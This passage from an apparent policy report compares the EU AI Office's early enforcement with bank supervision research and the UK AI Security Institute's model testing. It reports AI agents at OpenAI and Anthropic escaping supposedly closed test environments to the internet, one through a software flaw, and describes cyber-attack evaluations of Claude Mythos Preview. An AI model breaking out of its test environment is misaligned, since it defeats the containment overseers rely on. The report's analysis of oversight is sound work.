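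The ECB could also ask its other banks whether the same thing had happened to them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked on its own initiative, going through more than 140,000 of its test runs and finding the three break-ins. By September it had disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. The AI Office would have needed very little staff time to ask 10 or 15 providers the same question.

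In the Mythos case, the AI Office's position was even weaker compared with a bank supervisor's. A bank cannot use a new internal capital model until the ECB approves it, so delay hurts the bank and gives it good reason to cooperate. Anthropic needed nothing from the AI Office in April and could carry on with Project Glasswing while the EU waited.

The AI Office had contacts inside the companies. Matthieu Delescluse, the head of its AI Safety unit, said earlier in the year that the unit was talking to most providers, according to the Greek news site ot.gr, which draws on Politico. On 21 July his staff could ask OpenAI much the same questions that supervisors would have asked a bank, but for another 12 days OpenAI was free not to answer.

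## The first binding information requests, from August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's date.

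### Two sets of questions

In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 copyright requests is therefore probably the total for both sets. Virkkunen's figure of about 20 also matches the 20 missing training-data summaries that AIAL counted when enforcement began.

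The Commission did not name the recipients at first. By 9 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly known to be among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported, and Virkkunen said that Chinese companies were too. She had said earlier that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

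Press reports and Virkkunen's speeches give the outline of the safety questions:

- how the company protects its models, and the sites that house them, against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- whether it runs models in environments they cannot break out of;
- what access it gives outside evaluators, and what it did about their recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

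The Commission also enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. These companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summary.

Some older models are exempt for now. The law firm WSGR notes that providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

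The Commission does not appear to have published the letters or their deadline. Article 101 allows fines for wrong, incomplete or missing answers. But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which raises some doubt about whether the companies had to answer. Under the separate rules for AI systems such as chatbots, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly, while a request by formal decision is stricter. Article 101, which covers models, does not make that distinction, so a provider that ignored the August letter would have been taking a considerable risk.

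### Replies, follow-up questions and planned proceedings

In mid-October several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews wrote that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and had then sent them requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These requests were very probably the August letters, because the topics were the same and Virkkunen mentioned only one earlier round when she described the AI Office's work in November.

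By then the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the cases in which their AI agents had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, partly because the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

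In the latest known step, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of the story. There is no public sign that the Commission has opened a structured dialogue, evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a measure or fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. On 2 December it sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

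### One request from drafting to decision

The AI Office has not described how it handles a request internally, but the law and the events of the autumn show the main steps. A safety request to one provider illustrates them.

Technical staff first decide what they need to know. Lawyers then link each question to a duty in Article 53 or 55, because the provider can object to anything unnecessary for assessing compliance. Questions about the July incidents need particular care, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers tests before a model's release. One draft can serve all 10 companies, so this step takes little staff time per provider.

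The provider's engineers and lawyers then prepare the answer. WSGR advises companies to name someone responsible for each request and to check the reply for accuracy and legal issues. This should reduce mistakes, but it also encourages answers that disclose only what was asked.

When the reply arrives, staff at the AI Office check whether it answers what was asked. Most of the work comes after that. Staff compare the reply with the provider's model reports, incident reports and earlier statements, and with anything outside evaluators have found. Suppose the provider writes that it monitors its agents around the clock, but an incident report shows that it took three days to notice a problem. The AI Office would have to ask about the difference, wait for an answer and check that too. Finally, lawyers and managers decide whether to close the matter, continue discussions with the provider, evaluate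 the model or open proceedings.

The following figures are assumptions, meant only to show roughly where the time goes:

| Step | Working days per provider |
|---|---|
| Drafting, shared among 10 providers | 5 |
| Reading the reply | 10 |
| Comparing it with other evidence | 15 |
| Follow-up questions and answers | 10 |
| Legal review and recommendation | 10 |
| **Total** | **50** |

Ten such requests would take 500 working days. The roughly 40 people in the AI Safety unit have about 8,800 working days a year, at 220 each, so one round of ten would use about 6% of their annual time. A round every quarter would use about 23%. Even if each request took twice as long, they would have more than half their time left for other work.

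Testing takes far more staff time. If three evaluators need six weeks to repeat a provider's tests for one kind of risk on one model, that is 90 working days. Doing this for 10 providers with four major releases a year each, and for all four of the Commission's main kinds of risk, would take 14,400 working days, more than one and a half times what the whole unit has. The AI Office therefore has enough people to send information requests regularly, but not to check the most important answers by testing every new model.

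### What documents can and cannot prove

The AI Office can check compliance with some duties in the AI Act just by reading a company's documents. It can see whether the company has a copyright policy, a training-data summary and a plan for handling serious incidents, and whether it has kept them up to date.

The AI Office can also read the documents to check whether they agree with each other. If a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards above a certain score on a hacking test, and the model report gives a higher score, the report should describe those safeguards. The AI Office put similar questions to about 10 companies, so it can also see whether one gives its evaluators much less time or access than the others.

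The fine also makes the answers more trustworthy than voluntary documents, where a company that exaggerates risks embarrassment, because misleading the Commission in reply to a formal request can bring a fine of up to 3% of the company's turnover.

But a company can report only what it knows, and that may be wrong. Both companies' incidents this summer began in test environments that were supposed to be closed. According to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI's agent got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that stored packages for the test environment. If the AI Office had asked in June whether the environment was isolated, OpenAI could have said yes in good faith. A simple test from outside might not have found the flaw either.

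Anthropic's case was different because a configuration error connected its test environments to the internet. An inspector with access to them could have found this in minutes by trying to open a website, whereas the written description would still have shown a closed environment. Such checks would add much more to a document review than another round of questions.

The same problem applies to safeguards inside the model. A company may report that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test, but the number depends on who wrote the requests and how hard they tried. An attacker may need only one phrasing that works. Monitoring after release is just as hard to judge from documents, since a company can count only the misuse it caught. To check how well these protections work, the AI Office would have to run the model itself or send test attacks through the live service and see whether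 the company notices.

The AI Office can ask for raw records, such as test transcripts or system logs, instead of a summary. This is useful because its staff can then draw their own conclusions without running the model. But the records can take a long time to read. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion, and at one minute each, a single official would need more than seven working weeks to read them. Software can flag suspicious actions, but someone still has to decide what to search for. The company may also have logged too little.

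The questions about outside evaluators are probably the best in the August letters, because an evaluator has run the model and may have recorded results the company would not choose to publish. The AI Office could ask for the evaluator's full report and compare it with what the company did afterwards. This comparison is useful only if the evaluators are competent and independent of the company that gives them access. The European Commission has consulted experts on requirements for competence and independence. Virkkunen acknowledged that evaluating these models is getting harder and takes talent, expertise and time.

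### How the AI Office scores so far

By early December 2026 the AI Office met parts of the five-part test for continuous supervision:

| Part of the test | Conduct so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Regular data | Model reports under the Code of Practice and incident reports, but no known cycle of requests | Partly met |
| (b) Named staff all year | Contact with most providers, but no public sign of a team for each one | Unclear |
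| (c) Examinations it starts itself | Questions to about 10 advanced developers, then follow-up to two | Met on paper |
| (d) Its own testing | Contracts for outside evaluations and tests by ENISA, but no known evaluation under Article 92 | Mostly not met |
| (e) Checks on remedies | Questions about how companies acted on evaluators' advice, but no known orders of its own to follow up | Too early to score |

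The result for (c) is better than it may look, because after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic the AI Office asked other developers for information too, much as the ECB does with banks in its horizontal reviews. The weakness in (a) is more worrying. Three months after the Commission's powers began, Virkkunen said it had no overall picture of the incidents. Asking every provider a standard question each quarter would fix much of this.

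### A first step, or as much as the staff can manage?

Virkkunen defends the pace by saying that the first actions are always information requests and that investigations can follow. The law supports this, because an information request comes before any model evaluation meant to check compliance.

The Digital Services Act is a useful comparison because the Commission itself enforces it against the largest platforms. Their duties began to apply in August 2023. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and against several other platforms later. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, the AI Office will have moved at about the same pace, although Christoph notes that the platform enforcers had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

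Mätzler's analysis also suggests that the letters were competent. He found them less simple than their title, and he headed one section "The AI Office has done its homework". His firm earns money from helping companies deal with the AI Office, so he has some interest in companies taking the Office seriously, but he has also seen its approach from their side.

The less favourable reading is that the AI Office asks questions because it lacks the people to do more. The follow-up letter of 6 November still asked how many incidents there had been, three and a half months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. It went to only two companies, although a month earlier Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

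The delay is weak evidence of a staff shortage, though. Asking 10 companies how many incidents they had would have taken a few days of work, so caution about the exemption for testing, or the Commission's preference for informal talks, explains the delay better. The absence of any known model evaluation is stronger evidence, since testing is where the AI Office most clearly has too few people. But four months is a short time to gather answers, find them insufficient, choose an evaluator and arrange access.

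The first reading therefore fits the requests themselves better. The second becomes more plausible with each major release that the AI Office does not test. Proceedings against two companies would put more pressure on its staff, because the lawyers and specialists who prepare those cases also have to read the other providers' replies.

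## Whether more supervisors make banks safer: two American cases

The AI Office has enforced the AI Act for only a few months, so it is too soon to tell from its record whether more staff would achieve more. Bank supervision is much older, and economists have used American data to estimate what it achieves.

The effect of supervision on bank safety is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them most. A simple comparison would make supervision look harmful, since heavily supervised banks tend to have more problems. Researchers therefore look for cases in which supervisors' attention changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' health.

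### The office that moved to Dallas

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found such a case among savings and loan associations in the 1980s. These associations, also called thrifts, took deposits from households and mostly made home loans. They all followed the same federal rules, but regional offices called Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them.

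The ninth district's office was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted it since the 1950s and got it in 1983, after Arkansas lost influence in Congress. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides on their study, the office had to move to Dallas "as rapidly as possible".

Of the 48 people in the supervision department, 37 left rather than go, and the other 11 were mostly low-level administrators, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts. At 220 working days a year each, they had less than one day per thrift, including travel across a district of 550,000 square miles.

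Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in the ninth district with thrifts in other districts, which had the same rules but kept their supervisors. The ninth-district thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which gives less protection against losses. They were also more likely to fail. Their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. An insolvent thrift that stays open can keep taking big risks with insured deposits, and taxpayers may have to cover the losses.

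Two years after the move, the authorities urgently brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in an earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), that the extra risk-taking then stopped. This is the most persuasive part of the study because risk rose when the supervisors left and stopped rising when others replaced them.

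The main reason to doubt this conclusion is the Texas economy. Oil and property boomed there in the early 1980s and then collapsed, so thrifts might have lent recklessly and failed even with a full set of supervisors. The property market also weakened around the time the new examiners arrived, so the timing is less conclusive than it first appears. Kandrac and Schlusche partly addressed this by also studying commercial banks in the ninth district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors. The findings on lending are probably more reliable than those on failures, because failures are counted over a period that runs to 1990 and includes the worst years of the slump.

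The supervisors who left because of the move knew the individual thrifts, and their replacements had to learn about them from the beginning. The study therefore measures the effect of losing experience as well as staff. The case is also extreme. It gives good reason to think that removing nearly all supervisors is dangerous, but it provides little evidence about whether a team of 20 does better than a team of 15.

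### What a moderate increase achieves

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, divides its supervisors' time unevenly among banks of similar size, which provides better evidence on that question. It supervises banks through 12 regional Reserve Banks, each of which gives extra attention to the largest banks in its district. A medium-sized bank may be among the five largest in one district, while a bank of the same size ranks much lower in another.

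Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used this difference in rank in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016). They first checked supervisors' recorded hours from 2006 to 2014, which covered about 60% of bank holding companies but 96% of assets. According to their summary in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, a bank in its district's top five received 15 to 50% more hours than a similar bank outside the top five. They then matched top-ranked banks with similar lower-ranked ones and compared the two groups' results from 1991 to 2014.

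The published version of *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* finds that the banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loan portfolios, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make less profit, which weakens the common complaint that close supervision holds banks back.

Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) found that the benefit of more supervision appeared mainly in recessions. A government that cut supervisors during a boom could therefore see no harm for years and conclude that they were unnecessary.

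This design has a weakness too, because a bank's rank is not random. A bank that dominates its district may differ from its match in ways the data do not capture, such as closer ties to local borrowers. The researchers also measured risk rather than failures, because too few banks fail for a useful comparison.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) models how the Federal Reserve divides a limited number of supervisory hours among banks. In a model of this kind, supervisors move hours to where they do the most good, giving more weight to the banks they care about most, until moving another hour would no longer help. The value of one extra hour at that point is called the shadow cost, and it is high when supervisors are short of time. Risky banks attract more hours, and more hours also make banks less risky, so the researchers fit the model to real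 work hours to separate the two effects.

They found that supervision had a significant effect on risk and large economies of scale, so a bank with twice the assets needs less than twice the supervisory hours. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the largest banks, and average risk across all banks rose as a result. The shift may still have been right, because the failure of a very large bank does far more damage. But it shows the downside of concentrating a fixed staff on a few firms, and the AI Office would face the same trade-off if it assigned most of its people to the leading developers.

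An earlier draft by Eisenbach and colleagues reported that supervisory resources were tight around the financial crisis, the period when supervision was most useful, according to Byambaa and colleagues. But the model assumes that more supervision is always better, so it can estimate the size of the benefit but cannot test whether extra supervisors ever hinder one another.

### Silicon Valley Bank: the team and its hours

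The same researchers warned in another Liberty Street Economics post that a single failure is almost no evidence of the quality of supervision, because a prudent, well-supervised bank can still fail through bad luck. Silicon Valley Bank is a partial exception, because the Federal Reserve published enough about its own decisions for outsiders to judge them directly.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They did, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023.

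Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. He blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also wrote that supervisors had failed "to take forceful enough action".

Supervision of the bank did not keep up with its growth. According to the Federal Reserve, supervisory hours fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing quickly, and again in 2020, when the pandemic led the Federal Reserve to cancel examinations. Until February 2021 the bank belonged to a group of regional banks with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion. One official was responsible for supervising it, and examiners generally came from a shared pool for community and regional banks and may have lacked experience with larger, more complex firms.

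Once the bank passed $100 billion in assets, it was due a dedicated supervisory team, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had not prepared one in advance. In March 2021 the Reserve Bank asked for 12 more people, for a total of 20, and officials in Washington approved the request in June. By December 2022 the team still had only 15 people, five of whom worked on the bank's financial resilience. Supervisory hours rose sharply after the change, but through 2021 the bank received fewer supervisory resources than comparable banks.

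The Federal Reserve was short of staff more generally. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%. This figure exaggerates the extra work, because inflation accounts for part of the growth and larger banks need fewer hours of supervision per dollar of assets. Still, the Federal Reserve concluded that its resources for supervising Silicon Valley Bank seemed to have been insufficient.

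### From finding a weakness to acting on it

The supervisors nevertheless issued 54 findings from 2019 onwards, and 31 remained open when the bank failed. Twelve of these required immediate attention, including one from June 2020 that the bank had not resolved 33 months later.

Thirteen of the open findings concerned information technology, data or information security, and six concerned how the bank managed liquidity risk. Only one was specifically about interest rate risk, and it came less than four months before the bank failed.

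Supervisors had noticed serious problems much earlier. In November 2021 the new team told the bank that its liquidity risk management was below standard. That autumn the team also considered rating the bank's governance deficient. But the team and its superiors decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before.

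Supervisors waited for another examination, which in May 2022 found material weaknesses in the bank's board, risk management and internal audit. They formally lowered its ratings on 17 August, 18 months after the bank joined the large-bank group.

A deficient rating normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement in which a bank promises to fix its problems. Several offices at the Federal Reserve and California's state regulator had to work on the text. They also considered waiting for the results of further examinations, and they still had only a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

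In the meantime, on 1 December 2022, the team sent senior officials a memo on how the bank would fare in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of their balances. The team warned that further withdrawals could force the bank to sell bonds at a loss, which is close to what happened the following March.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it.

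These failures had different causes, and more staff would have fixed only some of them:

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would more staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours fell while the bank grew | Limited staff, pressure to reduce burdens, the pandemic | Yes |
| The large-bank team formed late | No plan for the change | Partly |
| Examiners may have lacked experience of complex banks | Expertise | Only with the right recruits |
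| Supervisors postponed the downgrade in 2021 | Reluctance to act without more evidence | Slightly |
| Staff dropped the technology agreement in 2021 | Expected lack of support from policymakers | No |
| The agreement of 2022 remained a draft | Slow procedure involving several offices | Slightly |

More supervisors would have helped most before 2021. They could have examined the bank's deposits and bonds while it was still small enough to change course easily, and, if policymakers had allowed it, started the large-bank work before the bank crossed the threshold. By late 2022, the supervisors already had most of the information they needed, and five more colleagues would mainly have gathered more information.

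### Were the rules to blame instead?

Barr's review partly blamed policy. After a change in the law, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion in 2018, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Officials also worried that supervisors would apply the stricter rules to banks still below the threshold, and this discouraged supervisors from preparing for a bank's growth. On this account, the Federal Reserve could have supervised Silicon Valley Bank too loosely even with plenty of staff.

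In a June 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democrats in Congress go further and blame Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, for changing the culture of supervision. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes that the 2018 reform was to blame and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. Rising rates explain why the bonds lost value, but they affected every bank, and supervisors are supposed to identify the banks that cannot cope.

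Others argue that supervisors had enough powers but used them on the wrong subjects. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared supervisors' work to management consulting and called for more attention to core financial risks. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) made a related recommendation, that guidance for large-bank supervisors require them to assess financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks.

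The argument resumed in September 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, presented preliminary findings from a review by the consultancy Starling. Supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling attributed their delay in acting partly to a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who could make decisions. It rejected the idea that the 2018 changes or an order from Quarles had caused the delay.

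There are reasons for caution about this verdict. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman presented it, and the preliminary part assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Senator Elizabeth Warren has also questioned the choice of Starling because of its connections to Quarles.

The two reviews agree with each other more than the politicians who cite them do. Both describe staff who were afraid to act without very strong evidence, and they disagree mainly about who made staff afraid. Barr's reviewers had already acknowledged that no formal policy required supervisors to hold back, so Starling's finding that Quarles gave no such order does not contradict them. Quarles left in October 2021, and supervisors postponed the downgrade that same autumn, so any habits he had encouraged could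 still have influenced them.

The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports that Bowman later claimed none of the 54 findings addressed the bank's core interest rate and liquidity risks. Her claim is true only in a narrow sense, because several findings did concern liquidity and one concerned interest rates, but they dealt with plans, limits and models rather than the size of the bank's exposure. Her broader criticism is fair, since a bank can improve its stress-testing procedure without becoming any less likely to suffer a run.

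### The Federal Reserve's cut of 2025

On 30 October 2025 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision division by 30% over a year, from 500 people to 350, according to Quartz's *Federal Reserve plans to cut banking oversight staff by 30%*. She thinks examiners spend too much time on procedures and paperwork, much the same criticism she made of the work at Silicon Valley Bank. She expects a narrower focus to make supervision more efficient and better at spotting serious risks. In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, a January 2026 speech, she said supervision could drift towards "subjective, politicized, or tangential issues".

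Warren said the cut would undermine financial stability. In February 2026 she and other Democrats demanded information about the changes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026). They particularly criticized Bowman's alleged removal of examiners at banks' request. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several people who said supervisors sidelined examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. In the same article, Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, warned that staff would learn they would be reprimanded and passed over for promotion if they pushed banks harder.

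Tarullo's warning is more worrying than the headcount. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated because they doubted their superiors would support them, and examiners who expect punishment for being strict will hesitate even more. If the allegations are true, the Federal Reserve is worsening the problem Starling identified.

The effect of the staff cut is harder to judge. According to *Bowman nega ter diminuído equipe de supervisão do Fed* (2026), Bowman told Congress in June 2026 that the number of examiners had not fallen nationally, although she expected to adapt staffing as banks merge. This can be consistent with the 30% cut, because the staff who carry out most examinations work for the Reserve Banks, while the 500 jobs appear to be mainly in Washington. The cut therefore has little in common with the loss of field staff in 1983. But Washington staff approve resources, take part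 in decisions on large banks' ratings and help write enforcement agreements. Removing some of them could speed up decisions or leave fewer people to make them.

By late 2026 Bowman had replaced senior supervisors, reduced staff and narrowed the issues examiners should pursue. On 6 October she announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, with fewer committees, as The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports. Examiners will stay where they are and keep their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The Federal Reserve has also introduced monthly reports that let examiners raise concerns directly with senior supervisors.

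EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman defended the restructuring again in testimony published on 30 November. The Federal Reserve has apparently not said whether the division has reached 350 people. The new structure is far from complete, since she planned to start interviewing regional leaders only in early 2027.

Clearer responsibility could have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where too many offices were involved in supervisory decisions. It will help less if examiners believe their leaders do not want bad news. If no major bank has failed since the cut, that is weak evidence about the cut's effect, because the benefits of supervision appear mainly in recessions.

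### What more staff can achieve

The first few supervisors probably matter most. They make it likely that someone will notice when a firm takes on more risk, which may discourage the firm from doing so. Hirtle and colleagues found that additional supervisors can still reduce risk at firms that already receive regular attention, but no American study shows how large a team should be. Silicon Valley Bank had 15 supervisors, about the estimated average for a large bank in the euro area.

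An authority also has to start recruiting before it needs the extra staff. The San Francisco Fed asked for more staff only after the bank had crossed the threshold, and it was still five people short nearly two years later. AI developers can release a much more capable model within months, so the AI Office has even less time to build a team after it notices the need.

An authority will be willing to act on what it knows only if its managers support strict supervisors, someone has clear power to decide, and deadlines stay fixed even when another examination might add evidence. More staff cannot substitute for these conditions, which cost little compared with salaries but can be missing even at an authority with a large budget.

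Staffing may matter more in supervising AI than it did in supervising Silicon Valley Bank during its last year. The bank's supervisors could use existing figures to see that deposits were leaving and bonds were losing value. For an AI model, the equivalent figures may not exist until somebody tests it. The AI Office can order mitigation only after an evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators could limit what it does even if it is determined to act.

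## The UK AI Security Institute: a public body that tests models itself

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, employs many people who can test a frontier model, but no law obliges developers to provide one. This is the opposite of the EU's arrangement. The institute's experience indicates what the AI Office would need in order to test models regularly, and how much testing can achieve without legal powers.

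### Staff, money and computing

The AI Security Institute said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, gives roughly 100 employees for the whole institute, but that figure probably counts only the technical staff.

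If the institute's 100 technical staff were divided among 10 to 15 AI providers, there would be seven to ten per provider. Dividing all 250 staff the same way would give 17 to 25, not far below the estimated 24 to 33 supervisors for an average large bank in the euro area. These figures overstate how closely the institute could follow each developer, because many of its staff do research or policy work that concerns no particular one. Still, the AI Safety unit, with perhaps 25 to 30 technical people, would have to more than triple that number to match the institute's 100.

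DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent ministry, planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to "maintain current operations". At an assumed €1.16 to the pound, £60 million is about €70 million, seven to ten times the estimated yearly cost of the AI Safety unit and its outside evaluations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute will have £100 million a year.

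Salaries probably take less than half of the £60 million. If each of the 250 staff costs £110,000, including pension and employer's taxes, the total is £27.5 million. The rest can pay for computing, contractors, new tests and research grants. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but others use them too, so that figure does not measure the institute's own share.

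### Why it hired faster than the Commission

Pay explains less of the difference than the advertised salaries suggest. Below senior level, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about €168,000), while the AI Office's advertised range went up to just over €100,000. But British income tax and national insurance reduce £145,000 to about £89,000 (about €103,000), and EU staff pay much less tax. Both employers pay far less than the leading AI companies.

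Nationality probably matters more. The institute can hire people from nearly any country for many technical roles, whereas the AI Office requires EU citizenship. Xander Davies, the American who leads the institute's team for breaking through models' safeguards, could not take the same job in Brussels unless he also had EU citizenship.

The British government also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could work like a start-up. The institute recruited well-known researchers early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, which must have made it easier to attract others. Its August 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers candidates "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. The AI Safety unit, by contrast, had no permanent head until 2026.

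The institute had no law to implement, so it could concentrate on hiring researchers, while the Commission also needed lawyers and people to draft guidelines. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted more than 150 British staff working on advanced AI and only about 30 people in the AI Office working on the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). Voss wanted a larger AI Office, but later counts also show a large gap.

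### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute gets unreleased models because developers agree to share them. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute "collaborates with leading AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but the terms on which Anthropic shared the model do not appear to be public.

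Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its findings six days later. The institute calls the work pre-deployment testing, so the work must have started before the announcement, but the institute did not say when or how many people took part.

The institute had already built the main test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute had run earlier models on the same network, so it could measure how much better the new model was.

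AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives these results:

- Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.
- It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.
- It succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks in a separate set of shorter exercises. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.
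- It could not complete an attack on a second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment.

The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulated ones had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Office would need this kind of judgement to decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and a developer reporting on its own model might leave out the qualifications or rely on them too heavily.

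Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. By May this version had completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, chance alone could produce a gap as large as 3 versus 6 about a quarter of the time. The second attack is better evidence of an improvement, because no model had completed it before.

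### What repeated testing takes

The May results show that a model needs to be tested more than once, because a developer can improve it without changing its name. Someone has to notice the new version, get access and run the tests again.

Repeating an existing test is fairly cheap. In each attempt, the institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Ten attempts would use at most a billion tokens and cost at most $10,000, assuming an average price of $10 per million. The AI Office could afford that many times over. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a better score. In July the institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated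 by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Developing the tests takes much more work. To measure how hard its shorter exercises are, the institute timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed all six of the longest exercises every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the institute can no longer use them to tell whether the next model is better. It is now building simulated networks with active defences.

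Even the institute would find it hard to test everything. Its 100 technical staff have about 22,000 working days a year. By the earlier estimate, repeating the important tests for every major release from 10 providers would take 14,400 of those days, or about two-thirds. The staff also have to do the research that keeps the tests useful.

### What the institute cannot do

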